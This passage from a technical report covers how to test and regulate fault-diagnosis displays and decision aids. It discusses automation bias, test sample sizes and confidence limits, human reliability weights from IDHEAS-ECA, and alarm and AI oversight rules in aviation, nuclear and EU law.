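| A brief noise spike, with no fault | Probable meter fault, leak not excluded | Check, then continue |

The first three cases begin with the same readings and message, but one is a process fault and two are sensor faults. An operator who always recalibrates F1 will get one of the three right. The fourth case should come without warning after a series of correct diagnoses, because operators who know the aid is about to fail will check it more carefully than they would at work.

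The engineers should record whether the operator's action was correct, how long it took, which of the necessary checks came first, and any wrong interventions, including failures to act. They should also stop some runs just after the decision and ask what the readings showed, as Manzey and colleagues did, to catch people who open the right reading without taking it in. A second group of operators should face the same cases with the existing display so that the engineers can tell whether the new one is better.

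Counting mistakes is not enough to choose between two displays. Suppose operators using display A ignore 20 per cent of leaks but handle every meter fault correctly, while operators using display B catch every leak but shut down needlessly for 30 per cent of meter faults. In a test with equal numbers of leaks and meter faults, operators make mistakes in 10 per cent of runs with A and 15 per cent with B.

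In the plant, however, only 10 per cent of these events are leaks. With the earlier costs of 100 units for ignoring a leak and 5 units for a shutdown, mistakes cost an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units per event with display A and 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 units with display B. Display B is therefore the better choice, although its operators made more mistakes in the test.

### How many runs are enough?

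If the true rate of wrong interventions is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate when a test produces no wrong interventions.

| Runs without a wrong intervention | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
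| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if operators make no wrong interventions in 60 test runs, the upper limit on their error rate is still about 5 per cent. A single mistake would raise it to about 8 per cent. These limits apply only to the kinds of fault tested, so 60 runs with leaks provide very little evidence about what operators will do when someone leaves a hose running.

The runs must also be independent, and 60 runs by six crews are not, because runs by the same crew share its training, habits and misunderstandings. If each crew always responded in the same way, its nine repeat runs would add no information, and the test would amount to six runs, with a limit of 39 per cent. The correct limit is probably between that and the figure for 60 independent runs.

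It is especially hard to test how crews respond to a wrong diagnosis, because each crew can be surprised only once. People who had already seen the AutoCAMS aid fail were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Sixty fair tests of a first wrong diagnosis would therefore need 60 crews, far more than one plant employs, but several plants with the same display could pool their results.

Small tests are much better at finding a bad display than at proving a good one safe. If 43 per cent of operators follow a wrong diagnosis, as in the first AutoCAMS experiment, a test with ten operators will almost certainly include at least one who does. If the rate is 5 per cent, the chance is only 40 per cent. A plant should therefore fix whatever a small test reveals, then keep recording how operators respond once the display is in use. It should also try to make the likely mistakes reversible,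 because no practical test will rule them out.

### Estimating error without enough tests

The FAA guidance states that quantitative assessments of the probability of crew error "are not currently considered feasible". The nuclear industry does make such assessments, using human reliability analysis. Analysts start with a base probability that a person will fail at a task, then increase it for conditions that make failure more likely.

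IDHEAS-ECA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, considers five kinds of mental work: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, reproduce its weights for poor interfaces. A well-designed interface has a weight of 1. Some of the others are:

| Shortcoming | Kind of work affected | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Related information is scattered or not available at the same time | Detecting | 1.5 |
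| The same shortcoming | Understanding | 2 |
| An indicator or alarm doesn't stand out from a crowded background | Detecting | 3 |
| Formats, units or symbols are inconsistent | Detecting | 5 |
| People interpret displays inconsistently | Understanding | 5.7 |
| Controls give inadequate or ambiguous feedback | Acting | 4.5 |
| Controls change state in a confusing way, such as resetting automatically | Acting | 10 |

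A weight of 3 implies that an operator who would miss a clear alarm once in 1,000 times would miss it three times in 1,000 on a crowded screen. At Texas City, the flows into and out of the unit appeared on separate screens, so an analyst could have used the weight of 2 for understanding.

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island fits the interface table less well. The light gave ambiguous feedback, which the table weights for errors in acting but not for errors in understanding. It did not cause the operators to switch anything wrongly, but they misunderstood where the water was going. An analyst who used only the ambiguous-feedback row would have missed this important error. The table also has no row for a display that presents the wrong cause as certain.

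Xiao and colleagues say that the data behind these weights are sparse for most of the five kinds of work, and that analysts' ratings of interfaces depend heavily on expert judgement. A figure such as 5.7 is therefore less precise than it looks. A test would need roughly 230 independent runs with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting whether a poor display raised misunderstandings from 1 to 5.7 per cent.

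The InSight-R software is meant to make the ratings more objective. It measures how crowded a screen is, how similar the names on it are and how far the cursor has to travel. In the test, six graduate students looked up values on a nuclear plant simulator, producing about three hours of data. The software's ratings matched those of experts 87.5 per cent of the time on average. The software may save experts some work, but this agreement doesn't show that its ratings predict mistakes.

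The paper reports that two of the three errors that affected a task's outcome occurred on poorly rated screens, but elsewhere it gives a different list of locations that places only one of the three on such a screen. Even if the lists agreed, three errors would be too few to show whether such errors are more common on poorly rated screens.

IDHEAS-ECA also models how long operators take. It assumes a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which a few people take much longer than the rest, with a fixed spread of 0.28. If half of all crews finish a task within 60 seconds, 95 per cent should finish within 95 seconds. That spread may be reasonable for looking up a value, but an operator who fixates on the wrong cause can take far longer.

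For example, the Davis-Besse crew took about 20 minutes to close their block valve, and the Three Mile Island crew took 142. If both times came from one such distribution, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by that much. Conditions at the two plants differed, but the gap suggests that this spread is too narrow for ambiguous faults.

Regulators have also had to guess how much a better display would help. According to NRC's *Task I.D*, the agency considered disturbance analysis systems, an early kind of diagnosis aid, after Three Mile Island. The agency assumed that they would reduce operator errors by 2 per cent and estimated the total cost at $363 million, but acknowledged that the benefits were extremely hard to quantify. Such estimates can help a plant decide which weakness to fix first, but they are a poor reason to skip a test with operators.

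### What current rules require

Most current rules concentrate on a duty to alert, which requires a display to show operators that something is wrong. A duty to disclose uncertainty would require the display to show that the cause is unknown or that several causes remain possible. For the tank, the message LEVEL FALLING could satisfy the duty to alert, and LEAK NOT EXCLUDED could satisfy the duty to disclose uncertainty.

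The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1322 requires aircraft alerts to help crews identify a problem and choose an action. The FAA rule that updated the alerting standards covered definitions, priorities, colours and performance, and aligned the standards with Europe's. Neither the regulation nor the update requires an alert to list the alternative causes or give their probabilities.

The FAA's newer guidance adds that indications should be "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". A message can be unambiguous without naming a single cause. THREE CAUSES POSSIBLE, for example, clearly reports that the cause is uncertain, whereas naming one cause without enough evidence would hide that uncertainty.

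NUREG-0700 is a set of guidelines for reviewing nuclear control rooms and their displays. The NRC calls it and its accepted substitutes the de facto design standards for evaluating US plants. Federal rules require applicants for new reactors to evaluate their designs against a review plan that refers to NUREG-0700.

Requirements don't guarantee good displays. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to install a display that brings together the most important safety readings. When its staff evaluated the displays at 57 reactors, a large percentage did not meet the requirements.

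For process plants, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover alarm management throughout the plant's life. Engineers are expected to justify each alarm and work out how the operator should respond. This is a good time to identify alarms whose possible causes need different responses, but the standards mainly address whether alarms are necessary, properly prioritised and manageable in number.

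Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to disclose uncertainty. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. A fault-diagnosis aid could be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The Act leaves aircraft mostly to separate aviation law.

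These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as utilities and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a confidence figure for each diagnosis, so a provider could argue that an overall accuracy figure in the instructions, with some training, is enough. But McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment supports showing uncertainty case by case, and a provider who takes the article's aim seriously should do so.

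### Requirements for an accelerator control room

*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out many of these ideas as numbered requirements. ACORN is a project to modernise the controls of the particle accelerators at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. Operators there also face ambiguous states. For example, the weather can affect how some magnets bend the beam, but no instrument measures this effect directly, so operators have to infer why the beam is slightly off.

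Several of the requirements would help with the tank. An alarm should identify the data streams that triggered it, so the operator would see L1, F1 and F2 together. The screen should show whether its data are live, which would reveal a frozen display but not a frozen sensor that is still sending values. After a command, the screen should show whether the action is pending, successful, failed or incomplete. A designer would have to base "successful" on a measurement of the valve itself to avoid repeating the mistake of the relief-valve light.

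The guide also makes testing compulsory. Before an alarm system enters service, actual operators must try it in live simulations. If an alarm has a time limit, these tests must show that operators reliably have more time than they need. The alarm and feedback requirements contain no duty to disclose uncertainty, but a laboratory could add one in the same style:

*If the readings fit causes that need different actions, the alarm must list those causes and name a check that separates them.*

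Engineers could test the display by giving operators the leak and the F1 fault in random order and recording whether they look under the tank before acting. If half of them finish the check within four minutes and a leak becomes serious after six, about 7 per cent would still be too late, given the spread in completion times that IDHEAS-ECA assumes. To bring this below 1 per cent, operators would need nearly eight minutes, or longer if some of them look in the wrong place first.
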